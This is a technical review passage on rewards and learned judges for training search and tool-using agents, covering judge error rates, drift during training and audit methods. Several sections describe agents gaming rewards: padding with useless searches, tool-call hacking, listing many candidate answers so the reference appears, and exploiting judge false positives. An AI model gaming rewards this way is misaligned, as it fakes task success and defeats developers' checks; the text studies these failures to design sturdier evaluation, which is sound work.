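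The evidence on the number of searches comes from rewards that contain no learned judge. *ParallelSearch* (2025) trains agents to split a question into parts and search for them together, using a reward that includes a term for the number of searches. Setting that term's weight to zero significantly increased the number of turns. Other rewards directly encourage retries. As Lin and colleagues define the reward for a system called ReZero, the first retry adds 1 and each further retry adds a little less, provided the format is valid. If each retry adds 90% as much as the one before, five retries add about 4.1 in total, regardless of what they find.

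In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that agents with several search tools can make calls that serve only to satisfy the reward, which they call tool-call hacking. When they trained an agent with rewards only for a valid format and a correct answer, its calls became concentrated on a narrow set of tools. That concentration alone doesn't prove exploitation, since an agent may reasonably settle on the tool that works best. Stronger evidence is that the agent's score on a set of biomedical questions fell from 38.9 to 31.8 when they added an irrelevant tool at test time. The score of an agent whose reward also required it to cite and depend on its evidence fell only from 45.6 to 43.9.

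Summaries give the agent the most direct influence, because it writes them itself. According to Lin and colleagues, a system called AutoRefine rewards the agent when the reference answer appears in the notes it writes about its results. Under that rule, an agent that can't find the birthplace of the director of "Jaws" could write down twenty American cities and earn the reward if Cincinnati is among them. A learned judge might give such a list a low score, but it would still be judging the agent's text instead of the evidence.

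### Useless searches that earn a reward

In ReSeek, an agent could exploit even a judge that makes no mistakes. Li and colleagues give the agent a reward of 0.3 for each verdict that agrees with the reranker's, so three useless searches, each correctly rejected, add up to 0.9 before discounting, compared with 1 for a right answer.

| Attempt | Verdicts | Answer | Total before discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
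| Three useless searches, all rejected; no right answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right answer without a search | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| One useful search, accepted; right answer | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Three useless searches, rejected, then one useful search, accepted; right answer | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 |

The attempt in the last row receives a much higher reward than the efficient attempt above it, so useless searches increase the reward even for an agent that can answer the question.

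Deliberately bad searches also make the verdicts easier. If a result is obviously useless, the agent can reject it and receive a reward of 0.3 with near certainty. If the agent believes that the reranker has a 60% chance of accepting a result, the formulas given earlier yield an average reward of −0.06 for either verdict. The reward for verdicts thus favours results that are easy to classify over promising ones that require judgement.

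When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards can discourage the agent from finding evidence. Suppose one attempt makes three useless searches and rejects them all, while each of the other three makes one useful search, accepts it and then answers incorrectly. The rewards are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, so the attempt that found nothing gets an advantage of +1.73 and the three that found evidence get −0.58 each.

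This case is inferred from the published reward values. Li and colleagues' agents answered more questions correctly with the reward than without it, so useless searching can't have taken over their training. Limiting the number of searches would contain the problem. Under the limit of four per question that they used for testing, the total reward for rejections could not exceed 1.2. Rewarding only verdicts on useful results would remove this incentive, but the agent would then get no reward for recognising a failed search, which is the skill that ReSeek is meant to teach.

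## Judges that lose accuracy as the agent changes

A judge's error rates can rise during training even if the agent never exploits the judge's mistakes. TPR and FPR are averages over the search results that a particular policy produces, and training changes those results. An untrained agent may write vague queries that return pages on unrelated subjects. A better agent writes specific queries, and when they fail, they return pages about the right person that leave out the needed fact. These pages are harder for a judge to reject.

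Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated pages and 40% of near misses, and neither rate ever changes.

| | First policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pages, as a share of irrelevant results | 80% | 30% |
| Near misses, as a share of irrelevant results | 20% | 70% |
| FPR | 9.6% | 28.6% |

The FPR triples because the agent has become better at searching. The TPR can also fall, because an agent that learns to work in steps retrieves more first-step evidence, which an answer-based judge tends to reject. Judges that read the whole trajectory are also exposed to changes in how the agent reasons and words its queries. All of this would happen even if the judge's scores were not part of the reward.

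### Three judges and 35 coding agents

The best measurements come from judges of task success rather than relevance. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 35 public versions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model repair software. The versions differ mainly in the underlying model and its settings. They solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of 250 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, according to the benchmark's tests. Three judges read each issue and the proposed repair, without the test results, and decided whether the repair worked. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding before it finished.

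| Judge | Median TPR | Median FPR | Range of FPR across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4% | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.9% | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.8% | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% |

The ranges partly reflect which issues each agent failed, so Li also compared failed repairs of the same issue. The judges accepted failed repairs from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct repairs, but that increase was smaller, so Youden's $J$ fell as the agents improved.

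Li found the same pattern in eight versions of another program, OpenHands, on the same issues. It also appeared in four web agents graded by human experts. All 15 automatic evaluators accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, though four agents are too few to rule out chance. Faulty tests don't seem to explain the pattern. When GPT-5.5 reviewed failed repairs that most judges had accepted, it disputed 23% of the test results, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. No person has yet checked GPT-5.5's labels.

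Near misses are a plausible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. If they were the cause, we might expect judges to accept more failures on tasks that other agents solved. Judges did so for the web agents, but they accepted fewer for the coding agents. The agent versions are also different models, not successive checkpoints from one training run, so applying the result to search agents is only an inference.

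### Comparisons that assume constant errors

Developers often use a judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. If both versions have the same TPR and FPR, the judged difference is $J$ times the true difference, which is too small but has the right sign. If the FPR changes between versions, the judge can show a difference when the true difference is zero.

Suppose the old and new versions of an agent both solve 60% of tasks, and the judge's TPR is 0.9 for each, but its FPR is 0.5 for the old version and 0.6 for the new one. The judge accepts 74% of the old version's attempts and 78% of the new one's, an apparent gain of four points. Li found a real case of this in a change of program and settings for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The success rate fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and by 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol.

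Across 20 pairs of versions and three judges, Li detected a shift in the judge's errors in 32 of 60 comparisons. Simulated judges with constant errors showed an apparent shift in about 1% of comparisons. The effect on decisions was smaller. In eight comparisons the judge declared an improvement that the tests could not confirm, and in three it missed an improvement that the tests detected. A simulated judge with constant errors disagreed with the tests even more often, probably because constant errors make real improvements look smaller.

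A change in an agent's habits can distort a judge's scores more than a change in its ability. In a set of customer-service conversations, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. The written policy told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, but the reference score didn't take the rule into account. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of the cases where it rejected a successful Claude conversation. A relevance judge's scores could shift in the same way if its rubric covers more than relevance and training changes how the agent writes.

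Correcting for the old version's error rates usually made the estimates worse. The correction uses the same formula that Cai and colleagues apply to rewards. In the invented example, it estimates the new version's success rate as (0.78 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 70%, so an error of four points grows to ten. In Li's data, the correction raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 comparisons. Some of this is sampling noise, which dividing by a small $J$ magnifies, but the correction did far less damage with simulated judges whose errors were constant.

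Rewards corrected with error rates measured before training carry the same danger. In the example with near misses, suppose the TPR stays at 0.9 and the developer keeps using the original FPR of 0.096. The later policy's irrelevant results then receive an average corrected reward of (0.286 − 0.096) / 0.804 = 0.24 instead of 0.

### Training the evaluator with the agent

One remedy is to update the judge along with the policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, use a single model both to search and to evaluate its searches. Before the first search and after each one, the model receives the question with everything found so far and writes a short answer. The F1 score of that answer, $\gamma_t$, measures how well the evidence supports an answer after $t$ searches. Search $t$ then earns

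$$r_t = \alpha(\gamma_t - \gamma_{t-1})$$

with $\alpha$ normally set to 0.5, and the final answer earns its own F1 score. The short answers are also training examples, each with $\gamma_t$ as its reward. Every update therefore trains the model to search and to answer from incomplete evidence.

One of the printed trajectories asks for the birthday of the director of "The Opposite of Sex".

| Evidence so far | Short answer | F1 | Reward for the search |
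|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | April 20, 1962 | 0.33 | |
| Passage naming Don Roos as the director | April 14, 1950 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Passage giving his date of birth | April 14, 1955 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The first search earns credit even though its passage, as printed, gives no date of birth. It earns that credit because the model recalled or guessed a closer date once it had the name. If the model had repeated its first guess, the search would have earned nothing.

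The search rewards add up to $\alpha(\gamma_T - \gamma_0)$, where $T$ is the number of searches, so useless searches can't accumulate credit as they can when the reward is a sum of separate verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with several evaluators. The averages below are calculated from their F1 scores on three multi-step benchmarks.

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
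| OASES, evaluator trained with the agent | 50.3 |
| Current policy as evaluator, without training for that task | 47.5 |
| Fixed Qwen evaluator, 7B | 47.8 |
| Fixed Qwen evaluator, 14B | 47.8 |
| Fixed Qwen evaluator, 32B | 47.9 |
| Fixed GPT-4o evaluator | 48.1 |
| Evaluator training, but no reward for searches | 48.4 |
| Neither | 48.4 |

Rewarding searches with any of the four fixed evaluators gave slightly worse results than using no search reward, and a larger evaluator helped very little. Training the model to evaluate didn't help by itself either. Only combining the search reward with this training improved results, by about two points.

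That gain is uncertain, partly because OASES scores 59.69 on the benchmark 2WikiMultihopQA in this comparison but 58.14 in the paper's main results. With the lower score, its average is 49.8, and it scores below three of the variants with fixed evaluators on that benchmark. The paper reports no repeated runs for these variants. It also does not test a fixed evaluator with the extra training examples, which would separate the benefit of an up-to-date evaluator from the benefit of practice at answering.

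Using the current policy as evaluator was the worst option, and another printed trajectory suggests why. After training only on search, the agent was asked what the East Sitting Hall in the White House was first used for. It found the passage and correctly answered "reception room". As evaluator, the same model read the same passage and answered "2,161,000", a number from an example in its prompt. All its short answers scored 0, so neither of the agent's searches would have earned credit. Training had apparently specialised the model in one format, and it became less accurate as an evaluator even though its weights were up to date.

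### Refitting signals from inside the policy

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, use small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. One estimates the probability $b$ that the policy can answer a question without searching. The other estimates the probability $d$ that its answer depends on the retrieved text. Neither asks whether a passage is relevant, but together they address a similar problem, that of rewarding searches that contributed something. The classifiers are fitted as follows:

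1. Copy the current policy and run it on 300 questions kept apart from the training set.
2. Have the copy answer each question without a search tool, and compare the result with the reference answer.
3. Delete the search results from each attempt that used them, keep the agent's reasoning, and have the copy answer again. If the answer changes, label the attempt as dependent on its evidence.
4. Fit the classifiers to predict these labels from the copy's activations.
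5. Use their estimates in the reward, and repeat the process about every 25 updates.

A right answer after searching earns a reward of $1 + 0.6\,d(1-b)$, minus 0.02 if the agent searched more than once. A right answer without a search earns $1 + 0.5b$, and a wrong answer earns 0.05. If $d$ is 0.9, a single search before a right answer earns a bonus of 0.49 if the policy probably can't answer the question from memory ($b = 0.1$), but only 0.05 if it probably can ($b = 0.9$).

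Cheng and colleagues compared fixed and refitted classifiers at checkpoint 150. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Classifier | 3B agent, fixed | 3B agent, refitted | 7B agent, fixed | 7B agent, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer depends on the evidence | 0.589 | 0.878 | 0.608 | 0.891 |
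| Policy can answer without searching | 0.482 | 0.786 | 0.501 | 0.804 |

The fixed classifiers lost most or all of their ability to discriminate. Part of this loss may be specific to classifiers that read a model's activations. Training changes those activations, so a classifier fitted to an old checkpoint can fail on a new one even if the searches look the same. A judge that reads text doesn't have this problem.

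The effect on the agent was much smaller. Without refitting, exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 0.368 to 0.357 for the 3B agent and from 0.475 to 0.466 for the 7B one, while searches per question rose by about 0.4. The classifiers affect only the reward's bonus for right answers, which limits the damage.

Refitting more often did not help. With a refit every 10 updates, the 3B agent scored 0.333, lower than with no refitting, and the 7B agent showed the same pattern. Refitting on 100 questions instead of 300 also did worse than never refitting. Cheng and colleagues don't explain this. Each refit may change the reward slightly at random, so refitting often or on few questions could add more error than it removes.

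A fixed judge also did well in the comparison with Search-G1. One baseline agent was trained with rewards from GPT-5, which used an unchanging rubric to score how well the evidence supported each answer. People checked both agents' answers and evidence on the same 600 questions, giving half credit for partial support. Search-G1 scored 0.360 and the agent trained with GPT-5 scored 0.355, a difference well within chance. Search-G1 had higher exact-match scores on all four benchmarks, but the rewards differ in too many ways to attribute this to refitting the judge.

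### Mistakes that judge and agent share

An evaluator that learns alongside the agent may learn the agent's mistakes. The risk is most direct in OASES, where the same model is both agent and evaluator. A model that confuses two people called Kevin McCarthy while searching will probably confuse them again when it evaluates the results.

OASES scores answers against a reference answer, so a short answer based on the wrong McCarthy scores 0. The shared mistake therefore usually denies a search credit instead of giving it false credit. A search can still get false credit when the model is right for the wrong reason, for example when it switches to the correct guess on a yes-or-no question after reading a useless page. The comparison also fails if the reference answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the outcome score would carry over to the rewards for searches.

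Search-G1 anchors its reward to the reference answer, which decides whether an attempt can earn a bonus, and to a deletion test, which measures how the policy behaves without its evidence and so doesn't rely on the policy's own assessment of that evidence. But a changed answer doesn't prove that the deleted text supported the original one, since removing a large block of text may itself disrupt the model.

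Evidence from other tasks is mildly reassuring. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge that adapted to a changing model improved from 92.61 to 93.95 on a fixed test of reward models, but such a test can't reveal errors that occur only on the new model's outputs. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that agents developed together with their evaluators did better than agents developed with fixed evaluators, and that adversarial objectives corrected faults such as self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. The second finding suggests that shared bias arises and needs a deliberate countermeasure.

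### The cost compared with human labels

Both methods need reference answers but no annotated passages, and their extra computation is modest. In OASES, the short answers make up 15% of the tokens the model generates in training, though this excludes the computation needed to reread the evidence. Search-G1 needs at most 1,800 extra answers per refit, compared with 16,000 training attempts between refits. It also runs the calibration searches and passes each training attempt through the copied model.

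Periodic relabelling by people takes far more work. To estimate a false positive rate near 20% to within five percentage points, a developer needs about 246 irrelevant results, which means labelling about 273 results if one in ten is relevant. If three annotators each spend one minute per result, that takes about 14 hours of labour. Repeating it every 25 updates takes more than 80 hours over 150 updates. Each sample would contain only about 27 relevant results, so the estimated true positive rate would still be uncertain by about 11 points. Retraining the judge would probably require more labels than measuring its errors.

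Reusing old labels avoids new labeling but doesn't detect the judge's loss of accuracy on the new policy's searches, because a fixed set contains none of them. Using the judge's own verdicts alongside new labels saves little labeling. For a typical comparison of two versions on 300 tasks, Li calculates that detecting a five-point difference requires labeling 217 tasks for both versions without a judge, or 202 with one.

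A smaller sample of human judgments can still show whether an automatic update has gone badly wrong. Cheng and colleagues had three annotators read 180 correct answers from each method and the evidence retrieved for them. The evidence failed to support 5.0% of the answers from Search-G1, 8.3% from the agent trained with a fixed GPT-5 judge and 17.2% from Search-R1. The sample was large enough to distinguish Search-G1 from Search-R1, but not from the agent trained with the fixed judge.

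## Testing a judge before training

The usual first test is to have a person label a sample of search results and count how often the judge agrees. For CW-GRPO, which uses a judge to divide credit among the searches of a successful attempt, Wang and colleagues report 95% agreement on 97 searches (93 of 97, according to their appendix). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true agreement rates consistent with this result, is about 90% to 98%. The judge is therefore right about most searches of this kind, but we can't tell from the agreement rate alone how often it accepts a useless one.

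### How many useless searches the sample contains

The annotator marked 58 of the 97 searches as meeting both of the judge's criteria (new, relevant information and sound reasoning) and 39 as failing at least one. A judge that accepted every search would have agreed with the annotator 60% of the time. The judge being tested agreed on 93 searches, or 96%. Its kappa is about 0.91 however its four errors were split between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

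Its false-positive rate is less certain. If all four errors were false acceptances, the rate in the sample was 4 in 39, or 10%, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 22%. If none were, the true rate could still be 7%. When a judge rejects all $n$ useless results in a sample, the highest FPR that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Useless results, all rejected | Highest plausible FPR |
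|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 39 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 330 | 0.9% |

The number of useless results a developer needs for the test depends on how rare relevant results are. With a TPR of 0.9 and one relevant result in ten, at least half of the judge's rewards go to relevant results only if the FPR is 10% or less. Finding no errors on 39 useless results is enough to establish that, but 13 are too few. If only one result in a hundred is relevant, the FPR has to be below about 0.9% for the same to hold, and establishing that takes about 330 useless results with no errors.

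Wang and colleagues used a more informative sample than a random one from training would have been. During training, the judge gave no credit to about 14% of the searches in successful attempts. If those verdicts were right, a judge that accepted every search would have agreed with a human on about 86% of them, and a random sample of 97 would have contained only about 13 useless searches. The actual sample contained more because Wang and colleagues chose attempts of different lengths. In attempts with one or two searches, 3 of 25 searches failed the criteria, compared with 24 of 42 in attempts with four or more.

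The difference between 40% useless searches in the sample and 14% in training may only mean that most successful attempts in training were short. The judge may instead have been more lenient on the training searches. If 40% of those were really useless, a judge that rejected only 14% would have missed about two thirds of the useless ones. Labeling a few dozen searches from the training run would show which explanation is right.

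The test has other limits. All 97 searches came from successful attempts. This suits CW-GRPO, which ignores the judge's verdicts on failed attempts, but the result can't justify using the judge to reward evidence found in failed attempts. Wang and colleagues also revised the rubric repeatedly during calibration. If they tested each revision on the same searches, the final agreement is somewhat inflated. Searches from the same attempt also tend to resemble each other, so the confidence interval should be wider than the calculated one.

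Only one person labeled the searches, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. The judge matched this annotator on 87 of the 89 verdicts the annotator felt sure about and on 6 of the other 8. In one of the printed searches, annotators might disagree about whether the returned passage is helpful or misleading. The question is when the person who was president of Notre Dame in 2012 began his tenure, and the passage says that John I. Jenkins became president-elect in April 2004. This identifies the right man, but the agent infers from it that his tenure began in 2004, and the reference answer is 2005.

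*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check for an agent that finds and calls software tools. The judge reads the task, the tool results and the final answer, then gives three verdicts. Utility, the verdict closest to relevance, is whether the tool results alone contain enough evidence for the parts of the task that need outside data. On 100 attempts labeled by people, the judge matched the human labels 89% of the time on the quality of the answer, 83% on its faithfulness to the tool results, and 81% on Utility.

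The interval for Utility is roughly 72% to 87%. Yue and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable, but they don't report how many of the attempts had enough evidence. If 80% did, a judge that always output yes would have scored 80%. The reward also depends on all three verdicts, and the published rates imply that all three were correct in between 53% and 81% of the attempts. A wrong Utility verdict changes the answer's reward by 0.5 or 1, on a scale from −0.5 to 1.5.

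### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw agreement depends heavily on the mix of relevant and irrelevant passages. Yu and colleagues collected yes-or-no verdicts on the 2019 TREC passages, and their figures imply that about 27% of the passages were relevant. A judge that rejected every passage would therefore have agreed with the assessors 73% of the time. The TPR and FPR below are calculated from the shares of passages that each model overrated and underrated.

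| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 73% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 73% | 0.42 | 77% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 0.37 | 72% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 0.30 | 59% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58% | 0.25 | 86% | 52% |

Qwen agreed with the assessors no more often than a judge that rejects everything, though it found most of the relevant passages. Kappa distinguishes Qwen from such a judge, but it combines both kinds of error. A developer can't see from kappa alone that Llama misses two fifths of the relevant passages while Gemma accepts half of the irrelevant ones. Youden's $J$ is almost the same for Llama and Gemma (0.33 and 0.34), although their agreement with the assessors differs by 12 points.

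An average of signed errors is even less useful. By that measure Llama was the best of the four, with a bias of 0.08 compared with 0.15 for Qwen, because the many passages Llama underrated offset those it overrated.

Kappa also changes with the share of relevant results, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, kappa is 0.70 when half the results are relevant, 0.40 when a tenth are, and 0.07 when one in a hundred is. Kappa on a TREC collection is therefore a poor predictor of kappa on a search agent's results. TPR and FPR change less between the two, provided that the irrelevant results are equally hard to reject.

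If relevant results are rare, a random sample contains few of them, which makes the TPR hard to measure. One remedy is to label separate samples of accepted and rejected results and weight them by how common each verdict is. Suppose a judge accepts 2,700 of 10,000 results, and a person labels 200 of the accepted results and 200 of the rejected ones. If 67 of the accepted results and 3 of the rejected ones are relevant, the estimated FPR is 20% and the estimated TPR is 89%. The FPR estimate is fairly precise, but the TPR estimate depends on only three missed results, so the true TPR could be anywhere from about 74% to 96%.

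### Good averages and bad groups

The next step is to calculate both rates separately for different kinds of question and query. For the TPR, the most important split is by step, because a judge that compares results with the reference answer may reject most first-step evidence. For the FPR, the most important split is by how the agent words its queries. The following numbers are invented.

| Query | Share of irrelevant results | FPR |
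|---|---|---|
| Names a specific person or thing | 60% | 6% |
| Names a general topic | 35% | 8% |
| Repeats the question's wording | 5% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 9.9% |

During training, queries that repeat the question would become more common and raise the overall FPR from an acceptable-looking 10% towards 70%. In a random sample of 100 irrelevant results taken before training, only about five would come from such queries, and the three or four errors among them would look like ordinary noise.

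A developer who looks for a group this bad can find it with few labels. Out of ten irrelevant results from queries that repeat the question, the judge would accept about seven, and the chance that it accepts two or fewer is below 0.2%. It makes sense to label ten or twenty results from each of many groups before labeling hundreds from the whole collection, since finding a very bad group matters more than measuring the average exactly.

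This test can only compare groups that the developer has defined. If the judge does poorly on long pages but the developer hasn't grouped the results by length, the bad results are spread across the groups.

### The calibration curve

For judges that return a score, a calibration curve compares the scores with how often the results are relevant. The developer sorts labeled results into ranges by score and plots the average score in each range against the share of relevant results. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number:

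$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\,\text{average score}_b - \text{share relevant}_b\,|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of results in range $b$ and $N$ is the total. An invented sample of 200 results gives the following.

| Score range | Results | Average score | Share relevant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
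| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The ECE is (100 × 0.08 + 30 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.35 + 30 × 0.40) / 200 = 0.195. The scores are too high in every range, and by the most in the top range, where the agent earns most of its reward. A perfectly calibrated judge would still have an ECE of about 0.05 on a sample of this size, because the observed shares vary by chance. In the range from 0.6 to 0.8, the 7 relevant results out of 20 are consistent with any true share from 18% to 57%.

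Easy results can make the ECE much lower. If the developer adds 800 irrelevant pages that the judge scores at 0.02 on average, the ECE falls from 0.195 to 0.055, but the gap in the top range is still 0.40. The curve is therefore more useful than the ECE, and the sample should contain results from the agent's own searches.

A score range can also look perfectly calibrated because opposite errors cancel. Suppose 40 results score 0.7 and 28 of them are relevant, which matches the score. Of the 40, 20 could be first-step evidence, all relevant, and the other 20 could be pages full of query words, of which only 8 are relevant. The judge then underrates the first group and overrates the second, but the calibration curve shows neither error.

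ECE doesn't measure discrimination either, as the judge that scored every passage 0.3 showed. For GRPO, the developer should take pairs of relevant and irrelevant results for the same question and count how often the judge scores the relevant one higher. Pairs from different questions would make the judge look better than it is, because the results in many of those pairs are easy to tell apart.

When a judge only answers yes or no, the probability it assigns to its answer is a poor substitute for a score. The models that Yu and colleagues tested were overconfident, and they were just as confident when reversing the order of two passages changed their choice. In about 75% of those cases, the model gave each of its conflicting choices a probability above 0.95. Reversing the order requires no labels, so it is a quick way to test any judge that compares two results.

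### Comparing passing and failing attempts

All these tests require relevance labels. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that used only the outcome of each attempt. The agents handled simulated airline requests, and an attempt passed if it left the booking database in the right state. A set of rules sorted each tool call into a type, partly by comparing it with a recorded correct sequence of calls, and the researchers chose a reward for each type by intuition. They then compared how often each type occurred in passing and failing attempts, using 5,952 saved attempts.

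| Type of call | Old reward | Passing | Failing | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a recorded call | 1.0 | 68.4% | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| Partial match | 0.5 or more | 54.2% | 45.8% | 0.5 or more |
| Read-only lookup | 0.3 | 50.1% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Other change to the database | 0.1 | 1.0% | 2.6% | −0.1 |
| Error | −0.1 | 12.0% | 88.0% | −0.1 |

Read-only calls, such as looking up a customer's reservation, differed by only 0.1 points, so Modecrua and colleagues set the reward for these calls to zero. They reasoned that a reward unrelated to success adds noise to the update.

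The table seems to mix two measures. The percentages for partial matches, lookups and errors each add up to about 100%, as if they were the shares of those calls that fell in passing and failing attempts, but the other two rows don't. If about 56% of attempts passed, as in the paper's training runs, then an even split of lookups means that a failing attempt contained about a quarter more of them on average than a passing one. Under either measure, the figures give no reason to reward lookups.

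The agent did better with the revised rewards. The larger of the two models, with 30 billion parameters, passed 58.0% of the test attempts before training, 54.0% after training with the original rewards and 69.5% after training with the revised ones. But it passed 68.0% when trained with the outcome reward alone, assigned with the same per-turn method. The test had only 50 tasks with four attempts each, so the extra 1.5 points could easily be chance. The 14-point gap between the original rewards and the outcome reward overstates the harm from badly chosen rewards, because Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of it to a lower learning rate.

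A developer could apply the same comparison to a relevance judge by counting the searches it accepts in passing and failing attempts. If it accepts them equally often in both, the counts show no correlation between the reward and success. This is a reason to examine the judge more closely, but it doesn't prove that the judge is bad. For example, every attempt at the perfume question has to find Britney Spears first. If all attempts find her and some fail later, passages naming her occur equally often in passing and failing attempts, even though no attempt could pass without them. The same may be true of the airline agent's lookups, because the agent has to find the right reservation before it can cancel it.

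Differences in question difficulty can even reverse the result. In the invented example below, a second search raises the success rate by ten percentage points on both easy and hard questions, but the agent mostly searches a second time when the question is hard.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a second search | 9 of 10 correct | 18 of 90 correct | 27 of 100 correct |
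| Without a second search | 72 of 90 correct | 1 of 10 correct | 73 of 100 correct |

Second searches occur in 27% of the passing attempts and 73% of the failing ones, so a developer comparing attempts across questions could wrongly conclude that they should be penalised. Comparing only attempts at the same question avoids this mistake, but it requires questions with both passing and failing attempts, and developers most want evidence rewards for questions where every attempt fails.

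The comparison can also make a bad judge look good. An agent that knows an answer from memory may pass after a useless search, so a judge that tends to accept the results of confident agents would seem to predict success. A reward chosen to match the outcome as closely as possible also adds little to the outcome reward. An evidence reward is meant to recognise a good search even when the final answer is wrong, but in this comparison every such search the judge accepts counts as an error.

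Modecrua and colleagues add a check that avoids most of these problems because it tests the reward calculation rather than the judge. They ran saved attempts through the full calculation and averaged the resulting advantage for each type of call. The original reward of 0.3 was meant to encourage lookups, but in failing attempts it contributed only about +0.05 to the advantage while the outcome contributed about −0.87, so the update discouraged lookups in those attempts. With a relevance judge, the developer could check in the same way whether useful searches get a positive average advantage and useless ones get a negative one.

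### Passages altered to test the verdict

A judge can agree with people on ordinary results for the wrong reason, for example because relevant pages usually share more words with the query. A developer can test for this by editing a passage just enough to change the correct verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests judges of answers this way, and also varies layout, wording and length in ways that should not affect the verdict.

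Judges can fail badly when only the decisive content changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model wrote two replies to each of 500 health conversations, one meant to satisfy a given criterion and the other to violate it. The judge accepted the good reply and rejected the bad one in only 37.7% of the pairs, while random guessing on each reply would get 25% right. Some of the failures may be due to errors in how the model wrote the replies, although the researchers checked the replies. This judge scored answers, so the percentage doesn't apply to relevance judges, but the same method can be used to test them.

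The table applies it to the passage that names Britney Spears as the singer of "Curious". The expected verdicts are for a judge of usefulness that has no reference answer.

| Change to the passage | Expected verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | accept | the judge misses intermediate evidence |
| Remove every mention of her name | reject | the judge responds to the topic |
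| Make it about a different perfume | reject | the judge confuses similar things |
| Say the same thing in other words | accept | the judge depends on shared words |
| Shorten it but keep the key fact | accept | the judge prefers long passages |
| Change the layout only | accept | the judge responds to formatting |

The right way to alter a passage depends on whether the judge has the reference answer. Suppose the developer changes McComb to another town in the singer's biography. A judge that compares passages with the reference answer should now reject the biography, but a judge without that answer should still accept it, because it still appears to answer the question. Changing the needed fact is therefore a poor test of the second kind of judge, and removing it is a better one.

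Alterations are often faulty. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) rewrites facts in the passages behind an answer to test judges that check answers against their sources. Each rewrite must pass five checks, including that the old fact no longer appears in any passage and that a faithful answer would change. Of 12 rewrites that changed a location, 3 failed. A relevance test needs the same care, because an altered page may still name the singer in a caption or a list of related products, and a judge would then be right to accept it.

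The reported result should be the share of pairs in which the judge gets both verdicts right. A judge that accepts everything passes all the tests where the verdict should stay the same and fails all those where it should change. Altered passages can reveal why a judge fails, but not how often the agent will retrieve a passage that triggers the failure.

### An exposure audit for search

An exposure audit tests the judge and the starting policy together. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from the starting policy and tested each pattern on 471 problems, using the prompt and settings that the judge would have in training. Their exposure figures correctly predicted the first flaw that policies exploited in mathematics.

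Their patterns were always wrong answers, but the same kind of query can return useful evidence for one question and nothing useful for another. For search, the frequency in the calculation should therefore count only the searches that return irrelevant results. An audit could run as follows:

1. Sample several thousand searches from the starting policy, using the questions, tools and temperature planned for training.
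2. Have the judge score every result exactly as it would in training.
3. Group the queries by pattern, for example those that repeat the question's wording or an earlier query, and read some of the rest to find patterns nobody expected.
4. Label a sample of the accepted and rejected results in each group by hand.
5. Multiply the frequency of irrelevant results in each group by the group's FPR.

The product is the group's exposure. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 searches return relevant evidence, and the judge accepts 90 of those 100.

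| Query that returns an irrelevant result | Searches | FPR | Exposure | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, returns a near miss | 400 | 15% | 60 | −109 |
| Repeats the question's wording | 80 | 60% | 48 | +59 |
| General topic | 300 | 10% | 30 | −115 |
| Repeats an earlier query | 100 | 25% | 25 | −5 |
| Easy but useless question | 20 | 90% | 18 | +28 |

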